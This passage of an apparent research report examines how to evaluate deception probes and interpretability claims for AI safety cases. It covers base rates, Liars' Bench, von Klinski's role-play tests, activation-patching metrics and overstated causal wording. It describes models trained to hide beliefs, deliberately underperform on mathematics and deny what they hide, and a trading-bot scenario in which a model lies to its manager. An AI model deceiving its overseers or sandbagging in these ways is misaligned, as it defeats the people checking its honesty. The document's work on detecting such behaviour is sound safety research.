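STARD requires a table that compares the test's results with the reference standard. Take an illustrative probe with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a service that produces a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
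| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. In a test set of 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, the same probe would raise 95 real alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but deception is 5,000 times as common in the test set. A developer who reports what share of alarms were real therefore has to report how common deception was in the test and how common it is likely to be in use.

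Whether 10,094 alarms are acceptable depends on the probe's intended use, which is also a STARD item. The probe would be useful for triage, since an alarm raises the chance that a response is deceptive from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. Human reviewers would need about 840 hours at five minutes per alarm, so the developer might use another model to check the alarms first. Anthropic's 2024 sketch includes a rule to withdraw a model after more than a handful of alarms. The probe would be useless for that rule because it would raise five false alarms in roughly the first 500 responses.

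Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many auditing tools, and is useful even if it detects only something that accompanies lying. Under the strong hope, it can justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. A safety case that relied on a probe finding no deception would need something close to the strong hope, which they consider far beyond current methods.

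### Confidence intervals

The counts in the two-by-two table also determine how precise the estimates are. If the probe catches 95 of 100 deceptive responses, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89% to 98%. If it wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 honest responses, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms per million honest responses. Researchers therefore need many more honest examples than deceptive ones, and honest examples are also easier to collect.

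These intervals account only for random variation in sampling responses of the same kind. They would not show whether the probe performs much worse on another kind of lie.

### How the probe performed on other lies

A medical study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers can make a test look better than it will be in a clinic, where many patients have other illnesses with similar symptoms. Researchers following STARD therefore report how they selected participants, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other conditions the rest had. For a deception probe, the equivalents of those other conditions include fiction, role-play and honest refusals. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. If 10% of the million responses were fiction and the probe flagged a fifth of those, it would raise about 29,000 false alarms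 instead of 10,000.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on paired instructions performed close to chance on most of these datasets at the benchmark's threshold.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later looked for the reasons. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared their false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant. Apollo's main probe had an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When they placed both true and false answers after the same character instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

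They suspected that the probe was partly detecting disobedience. To check, they asked the model simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The probe usually scored the correct answer as more deceptive, with an AUROC of 0.170. A new probe, trained on examples in which the instructions demanded wrong answers, reached 0.976 on the characters test. Its designers expect there are other misleading cues they have not found.

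Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief or a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and tested Apollo's method on them. When asked directly, the models denied what they were hiding. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, those figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 71% to 5%.

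The table compares results for probes built in Apollo's style. The models, layers and training details differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B's lies under new instructions | 0.971 | Al Zami and colleagues |
| False answers in character, true answers as the assistant | 0.862 | von Klinski and colleagues |
| Five Liars' Bench datasets, average | 0.778 | Al Zami and colleagues |
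| Models trained to hide a behaviour or belief | 0.75 | Cooney and colleagues |
| Ten datasets on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, average | 0.689 | Natarajan and colleagues |
| True and false answers after the same character instruction | 0.438 | von Klinski and colleagues |

The AUROCs behind the Gemma 2 9B average range from 0.374 on one set of lies to 0.984 on another. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. High accuracy on familiar lies is therefore easy to obtain and is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic found the same pattern when it fine-tuned open models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training and only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

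Readers also need to know which analyses were exploratory, as results from Natarajan and colleagues show. The probe that did best on a separate validation set averaged 0.721 on the ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. They call the higher figure a ceiling, and recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it. A developer who reported 0.797 as the performance of a single probe would be overclaiming.

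By November 2026 detectors had improved, but not enough for a safety case to rely on one. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The best caught an average of 47% of the lies on Llama 3.3 70B, and the Apollo-style probe caught 32%. Those thresholds also favour the detectors, because a developer would need labelled examples from each dataset to set them.

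A 2026 competition, Aletheia's Quest, tested detectors on datasets the entrants had not seen. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes competing against 18 other teams on three families of models. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that an Apollo-style probe would have come fifth of 30 entries on the eight datasets they could use, with an average AUROC of 0.784. The winner of the track that allowed access to model internals prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

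### What the probe's silence is worth

In the two-by-two table, five of the 989,906 unflagged responses are deceptive, or about one in 198,000. The rate among all responses is one in 10,000, so a response is about 20 times less likely to be deceptive if the probe doesn't flag it.

That calculation assumes that the probe catches 95% of the deception that occurs in use. Researchers can measure sensitivity only on responses they already know to be deceptive. In use, nobody sees the cases the probe misses. If those cases differ from the tested ones, the true sensitivity could be much lower. Using the results above as examples, and keeping the false positive rate at 1%:

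| Sensitivity in use | Basis for the figure | Missed, of 100 | Unflagged responses that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Illustrative probe | 5 | 1 in 198,000 |
| 73% | Apollo's role-playing dataset, corrected threshold | 27 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 32% | Average on Liars' Bench datasets | 68 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 5% | Implied for models trained to lie | 95 | 1 in 10,400 |

In the last row, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a response is honest. A probe whose sensitivity equaled its 1% false positive rate would provide no information, because it would flag deceptive and honest responses equally often.

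A mixture of the rows is more likely than any single row. If the probe caught 95% of the deceptive responses that resembled the tested lies and 1% of the rest, and each group made up half the total, its overall sensitivity would be 48%. The developer would still report 95%, because its test set would contain only the first group.

Percentages can make a probe's contribution hard to see. A developer could truthfully write that 99.9995% of unflagged responses are honest, when 99.99% of all responses would be honest without the probe. To show what the probe contributes, the developer would need to give both figures and explain why it expects the measured sensitivity to hold in use.

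### Staged lies as a reference standard

A doctor can often check a scan against a biopsy. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a model is deceiving someone, so they usually arrange for it to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one Liars' Bench dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it identifies models that are following instructions, while the worry in a safety case is a model that deceives without being asked.

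Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not have enough examples they can confidently label. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned to react to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

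In other apparent lies, the model may be acting. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about snapping to attention, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would label this dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about the insider trading test, on which Apollo's probe did well. In that test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on an illegal tip and then lie about it to its manager.

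A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If Gemini then denied being Gemini, the denial might be sincere.

This is a particular problem for Apollo's probe because its training examples come from a model told to pretend to be deceptive. A probe that detected pretending would do well in training and in any test that involved playing a deceptive character, but it might miss a model that was really deceiving its developer. Smith and colleagues argue only that, without real examples of deception, nobody can check whether it would.

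Researchers also disagree about which answers a probe should flag. von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's false answers as lies, because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Natarajan and colleagues think developers would prefer a probe that ignores harmless role-play. Such a probe would fail the test with the characters, so the same result could be a success or a failure depending on which answers the probe is meant to flag.

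Cooney and colleagues tried to build a better reference standard by keeping only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. This is much better evidence of a hidden belief than a wrong answer the model was told to give. Selecting cases this way also favours detectors that read the reasoning, and the one they tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far above that of Apollo's probe. STARD includes an item on a related problem, whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test's results.

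The method is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have a way to detect the lie. Lies that no existing method can detect never enter the test set, so measured sensitivity will tend to be too high.

Simple labelling mistakes matter too. Cooney and colleagues had a model check one Liars' Bench dataset, and it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If none of those responses were lies, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the labelled lies. They may still have been lies, since a model can believe a wrong answer and say something else.

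A report on a deception probe should therefore disclose:

- the definition of deception, who or what applied it, and whether they could see the probe's scores;
- how each group of lies arose (by instruction, role-play, pressure, training or spontaneously), with the number of cases and the detection rate for each;
- the evidence that the model believed something else at the time, and how many cases the researchers excluded because they lacked such evidence;
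- how often a second assessor disagreed with the labels;
- whether the honest responses included some with the same instructions, roles and wording as the lies.

If there were no spontaneous cases of deception, the report should state this explicitly. The developer can then claim that the probe detects certain staged lies at a reported rate, and the safety case can list the possibility that spontaneous deception looks different as an unresolved defeater.

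## Checklists for auditing an interpretability study

An explanation of how a model computes its answers is harder to score than a deception probe, and interpretability researchers have begun to propose their own checklists. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue for such checklists in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, citing two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism.

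Both papers studied small neural networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of objects. For example, given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, a network must output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that each neuron detects whether the answer belongs to a certain set, such as the rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. If the answer is not in the set, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside it.

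*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers were right about individual neurons but that neither fully explained how the neurons work together. It proposed that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, which produces both patterns. To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs meant to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Across 100 networks, the program based on Stander's explanation never proved an accuracy above 0%. The program based on the new explanation proved nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

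Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on experimental methods that made the two papers impossible to compare. Stander's team had tested its explanation by intervening on a network, as a good checklist would recommend. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results still supported it. An auditor who asked only whether the team had run causal tests would have passed the paper, so auditors also need to ask whether the tests could fail if the explanation were false.

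### Fourteen pitfalls

Lan and colleagues list 14 pitfalls, the last four of them specific to one method, with a guideline for each:

| Pitfall | Guideline |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the chosen examples but fails on broader data | Test it on altered inputs and held-out data |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random samples or all the data, and report failures |
| Nobody ran a sanity check | Run the method on random models or scrambled labels and check that the result gets worse |
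| The evidence is only correlational | Use ablation, patching, or tests of necessity and sufficiency |
| Other explanations fit the same evidence | Test alternatives and quantify uncertainty |
| Automated labels make meaningless features look meaningful | Test features causally and compare them with features from random models |
| Features change from one training run to another | Check that several runs recover the same features |
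| Other pathways compensate for an ablated one | Try several ablations and kinds of intervention |
| Researchers describe the model as if it thought like a person | Describe operations and causes instead |
| The result depends on prompt format or data | Vary the templates, datasets and seeds |
| Probing: a correlation passes for a cause | Follow the probe with interventions |
| Activation patching: the choice of corrupted prompt changes the result | Use several kinds of prompt and track the variation |
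| Sparse autoencoders: a feature is inactive in some cases of its supposed concept | Measure how many cases it catches, and intervene to check the misses |
| Steering: the effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Test on diverse benchmarks |

The sanity check matters because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which describes this problem, takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions.

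Most of the 14 guidelines cover how to conduct a study, not what to report. For example, a team could satisfy the guideline on training runs with two runs or fifty, so readers need to know how many runs there were and how often the feature reappeared. The study of the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small reported both figures.

### Auditing a heart-attack model

Lan and colleagues show how an audit might work with an imaginary study. Clinicians use a model to decide whether a short description of a patient suggests a heart attack. Researchers apply activation patching and report that they have found the components that do the reasoning. If they are right, developers could adjust only those components when medical guidelines change. The auditors take nine steps:

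1. They define the behaviour. The model must label a description urgent when it includes symptoms such as chest pressure and radiating arm pain.
2. They record the exact model version, code, random seeds, hardware and test data.
3. They read a sample of the original prompts and the corrupted versions, in which realistic alternatives replace the key symptoms.
4. They confirm that the corruption reduces correct urgent labels but leaves the text fluent.
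5. They retrace the search from large parts of the model to individual attention heads and word positions, and find effects where the study reported them.
6. They record how the model performs on clean prompts, corrupted prompts, and corrupted prompts with patching.
7. They reproduce the main plots with new seeds and held-out prompts, and get effects of similar size.
8. They examine the metric. The study measured success only by the probability of the urgent label. When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one.
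9. They reject the central claim and ask the researchers to repeat the study with a better metric, chosen in advance.

The auditors did not find the flaw when they reproduced the plots in step 7 because they were still using the study's own metric. An outsider who reran the code and got the same numbers could have certified a false conclusion.

### Probability and logit difference

Let *x*′ be a corrupted prompt, *M* the model, and *M*ₖ the same model with the activation of component *k* copied from the clean prompt. The patching score for that component is

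Δ(*k*) = *F*(*M*ₖ(*x*′)) − *F*(*M*(*x*′)),

where *F* is the metric. A large score suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour. It does not show that a whole circuit is correct. Lan and colleagues add a minimality condition, that removing any one component must make the circuit match the full model less well. Backup components, such as those in GPT-2 small, complicate this test.

The choice of *F* matters because an output's probability depends on the scores of all possible outputs. The model gives each output a score *z*, called a logit, and the output's probability is exp(*z*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all outputs. An output can therefore become more probable because the logit of an unrelated output fell. The logit difference, *z*(urgent) − *z*(non-urgent), does not depend on the logits of unrelated outputs.

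Lan and colleagues give no figures for the triage model, but some invented ones show how the two metrics can disagree. Suppose the model can also answer "unclear", and that patching one component only lowers the logit for that answer:

| Output | Logit before patching | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 1 | 9% | 24% |
| Non-urgent | 2 | 2 | 24% | 67% |
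| Unclear | 3 | 0 | 67% | 9% |

Measured by probability, the component seems important, because patching nearly tripled the chance of an urgent label. The logit difference is −1 both before and after, so the component scores zero on that measure. Patching made both labels much more likely without changing the model's relative preference between them. If it had raised the non-urgent logit to 2.5, the probability of "urgent" would still have risen, to 17%, while the logit difference fell to −1.5.

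This disagreement requires a third possible output. If a model can answer only "urgent" or "non-urgent", the probability on any one prompt rises exactly when the logit difference does, although averages over many prompts can still diverge. Lan and colleagues do not specify the outputs of their imaginary model. A patching report should list the model's possible outputs so that readers can tell whether this flaw is possible.

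Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that activation patching can miss attention heads when effects are measured by probability. On the names task, GPT-2 small has two heads, called negative name movers, that lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping one name, which left the right answer with an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability cannot go below zero, no head's patching score could be below −0.03. They counted a head as detected if its score was two standard deviations from the mean, in this case −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it by probability but detected it by logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads.

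Small probabilities also make scores hard to compare. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it cancels out the effect of components that raise the scores of all names equally. But the logit difference also rises when a component only suppresses the wrong answer.

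Results would still vary if every study used the same metric. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the metric was the largest single source of disagreement between analyses of circuits, but standardising it would have reduced the rate of disagreement only from 73% to 59%. Zhang and Nanda found that results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject did.

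The nine audit steps do not include a check of how precise the scores are. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarise such experiments with a single estimate, even if they monitored the results as they came in or directed the tests toward suspected failures. Asiaee proposes a statistical method designed to remain valid in both situations.

### Tracing a claim to its assumptions

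When the metric fails in the triage study, readers need to know which conclusions depend on it. Citations are little help because they usually refer to whole papers. Lan and colleagues propose software that links each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. Users could trace what each of those depends on, mark links as weak or strong, and stop when they reach assumptions they accept. If an assumption proved false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert anyone following them.

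One way to calculate the change is probabilistic soft logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, a claim that needs both *A* and *B* gets the value *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. Suppose the study's central claim needs three statements to hold:

- the corrupted prompts remove the relevant symptoms (0.95);
- the effect reproduces on new prompts (0.90);
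- the metric tracks the model's decision (0.90).

The claim then has a value of 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 − 2 = 0.75. If the audit lowers the last statement's value to 0.20, the claim's value falls to 0.05. The separate claim that corruption reduces correct urgent labels keeps its value because it does not depend on the patching metric. The arithmetic matches the sum of doubts method that Barrett and colleagues applied to safety cases, although a truth value is a degree of support, not a probability.

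This method's weakness is that a missing assumption makes a claim look stronger. If nobody had listed the statement about the metric, the central claim would have scored 0.85 and the audit's discovery would not have changed that score. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that no map of a claim's dependencies is complete and that researchers will disagree about what belongs on it. They would let people keep competing maps, and they treat the scores as suggestions for humans to check.

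Lan and colleagues also want a public platform where researchers can attach small corrections and failed replications to the claims they affect. Such results often stay in forum comments. In one comment, a researcher reanalysed the names circuit in GPT-2 small with causal scrubbing, a method that randomises whatever should not matter if the explanation is correct. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, which suggests that the explanation is weaker than the published figure of 87% implies. The platform depends on active users, and the team had not yet recruited any.

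A simple automated auditor gives a language model a written explanation of a circuit and prompts it to check whether the explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. A toy explanation of the names circuit passed eight of ten items. It failed the items on repeating the analysis with different seeds and on exploring ties, where researchers could have removed any of several equally unimportant components. One of the eight passes was for a claim to have found a minimal circuit, which is not evidence that the circuit is minimal.

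An auditor that reads only a study's text has to trust its account of the work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that also examines and runs the code behind interpretability research. In 30 pieces of research by humans and AI agents, the system found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Lan and colleagues' audit begins after a study is finished. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure that researchers must plan before they see the test data. It has three stages:

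- Predict: derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register how to test it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new models.
- Intervene: change the mechanism directly, with controls, and measure whether larger changes have larger effects.
- Validate: test whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried the procedure on simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of true cases. Interventions on the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

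Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds. This shows readers that the procedure can reject a plausible idea, and it lets them account for the number of ideas Bugaud tried. A safety case that described only the successful hypotheses would leave out both facts.

The procedure is hard to apply to a frontier model because it tests claims about a population of models. A researcher can train 300 small recurrent networks, but a developer usually has only one model to release. The developer's interpretability team could test a prediction on many model organisms, but it would have to argue that they resemble the released model. The team could more easily register thresholds and count rejected hypotheses, since neither requires a second model.

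### Three tests for a method

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three requirements that an interpretability claim must meet before anyone can use it to evaluate a model. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and when they perturb the inputs. It is predictive if it implies how the model will behave under untested conditions.

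The main example is a translation model that uses the masculine Spanish word for "the" when an English sentence mentions a doctor. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would indicate bias, or "male", which would not. Both explanations reproduce perfectly on the training data. They make different predictions about a female doctor, and a developer can use only that difference to decide whether to intervene.

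Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each word | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

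No method meets all three requirements. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and some are better supported than others. They make a detailed case against sparse autoencoders, including the example of a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They say much less about probing. Probing's "yes" rating for reproducibility also needs qualifying, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the performance of deception probes depends heavily on the wording of the training instructions.

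A rating for a whole method is also of limited use to safety case readers, who have to judge a specific claim. If a team recovered the same sparse autoencoder feature in ten runs and used it to make a correct prediction, their claim about that feature would deserve more trust than the "no" in the table suggests.

### Whether it is too early

Lan and colleagues want to start drafting and debating interpretability guidelines now, because they think the field may become too large and varied to organise if researchers wait. One objection is that the field is too young for standards, which might restrict methods and discourage exploration. They reply that they don't want to impose a finished set. Another objection is that methods change too fast. They answer that general approaches such as patching and steering will last, much as good programming practice has outlasted particular software tools.

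The objection has some force against rules about how to conduct a study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), published in November, argues that researchers still lack a general logic for inferring claims about mechanisms from experimental results. A rule that everyone must use the logit difference could look mistaken in a few years. Reporting rules are safer, because researchers can agree to state which metric they used without agreeing on which is best. MIAME, one of the precedents that Lan and colleagues cite, is a set of reporting rules. Published in 2001, it lists the minimum information that biologists should report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

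Another worry, which Lan and colleagues share, is that a completed checklist will give people false confidence. They write that passing an audit makes a study more credible but does not prove it sound, since the audit may have missed something. They also write that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and they want checklists to be one consideration among many.

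That advice may be lost when an audit is summarized. The triage study passed seven checks and failed one. An executive might read that as a score of 88%, but the one failure invalidated the study's central claim. An audit report should therefore name each failed item and the claims that depend on it, and leave out the total score.

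## Causal claims that go beyond the evidence

Researchers can run a sound experiment and still overstate the result. Suppose they train a probe that predicts, from a model's activations, whether the model will refuse a request. If they write that the model "encodes refusal" at that layer, a reader may conclude that the model uses this information when it refuses, which a probe cannot show. A developer relying on that conclusion might alter the layer to make refusals more reliable and find that nothing changed.

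*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. At the level of association, researchers only observe the model, noting which prompts it refuses and checking whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. If the activations do predict it, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as a violent subject, that affects both these activations and the model's answer.

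At the level of intervention, researchers replace the layer's activations with values they choose, leave the rest of the computation intact, and compare the refusal rate with the usual one. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

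A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak gets a model to give a harmful answer, researchers might ask what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run only.

Researchers can test some counterfactual claims about neural networks directly because, as Asiaee notes, a network's output is fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed. For example, they can rerun a jailbreak with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. If the model chooses its words at random, they also have to keep the random choices the same. For claims like these, Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes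 that interventions on a model's representations often fail to produce true counterfactuals, and treats the model as a system of equations to generate them.

The same difficulty arises when a counterfactual question is about a concept. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous?" has no answer until researchers know which change in activations amounts to recognising danger and what else should stay the same. Most counterfactual questions in a safety case are about concepts.

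### What common methods can show

Joshi and colleagues compare the claims researchers often make for each method with what the evidence supports:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents this concept | A classifier can predict the concept from the activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own concepts | A few active features at a time can reconstruct the activations | Association |
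| Automated feature label | The feature means what its label says | The label predicts which new text makes the feature active | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This is the circuit for the behaviour | Ablating or patching these components changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

A study can reach a higher level of evidence by combining methods. If a team ablates a sparse autoencoder feature and refusals fall, it has interventional evidence that the feature affects refusals, but not that its label is correct. For example, a feature labeled "harmful request" might respond to any mention of chemistry, and ablating it could still reduce refusals on a test set full of questions about poisons.

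### A pilot count of overstated wording

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to find out how often wording exceeds evidence. They assigned each claim a level for its method and a level for its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method. A probing result described with "encodes" has a gap of two levels, and a patching result described as "the circuit" has a gap of one.

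Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. Authors were not just saving space in their abstracts, since the rate was 53% both there and elsewhere in the papers. It did vary with the type of paper, although some groups were very small:

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
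|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating stored knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation or benchmark | 5 | 45% |
| Applied or production | 7 | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's level and 0.56 for the wording's level, the latter below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording's level for only 34% of claims.

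Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47% to 54% of claims have a gap. The lower figure doesn't count 12 claims whose wording may be mere convention. Results varied more widely between coders, from 34% for one model to 66% for another. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when it used the fixed prompt.

The coding rules also conflict with the advice to authors. The coders' guide places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association. A claim that follows the checklist could therefore still be counted as a gap.

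Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It measures what a reader could conclude from the wording alone. The coders assigned "may encode" the same level as "encodes" and ignored qualifications elsewhere in a paper. One paper in the sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was a stronger claim than its method supported, but several groups have replicated its findings.

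Wording still matters in a safety case because the decision-maker may read only the summary, which is also why spin in clinical abstracts matters. Wording is also easy to fix. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers for careful wording, and both describe what a method did rather than what the model does internally. One, on probes in a production system, reports that "probes fail to generalise".

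### Identification assumptions

A claim can be at the right level and still go beyond what the evidence can establish. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings will not tell them apart, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, two explanations of a model may predict the same result for every experiment a team has run. To choose between them, the team needs either a new experiment or an identification assumption, which is a condition that must hold for the data to single out one answer.

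Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely state these assumptions. Authors instead report a score that shows the method had some effect, and let it stand as support for the causal claim:

| Method | Score that authors report | Assumption the score does not test | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the model's output | The patched components are the only route to the behaviour | The patch activates a route the model does not normally use |
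| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own features | A dictionary of another size divides the activations differently |
| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in performance | The concept is confined to the part removed | The information is also elsewhere, so nothing changes |

As an example of these failures, Lin and Liu cite a sparse autoencoder experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

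They first audited ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. Five used a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three more did so with caveats, and only two, both critiques of existing methods, separated them clearly. One person did all the coding, and some of it looks harsh. For example, the audit records no test that could have falsified the names circuit in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues searched for missing components and reported the failures they found.

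In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and recorded no dedicated section in any of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding. But the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its venue. An abstract does not reveal whether the paper has such a section, so the result adds little to the evidence from the original ten.

The other counts depend on the coding rules. Resolving coders' disagreements in the paper's favour left 19 of 30 papers using a score in place of assumptions, while resolving them the other way gave 26. The coders agreed little on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). When another person recoded the papers, agreement with the settled codes on that question fell to 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this ambiguity supports their case, since coders would not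 disagree if authors stated their assumptions plainly. That is plausible, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

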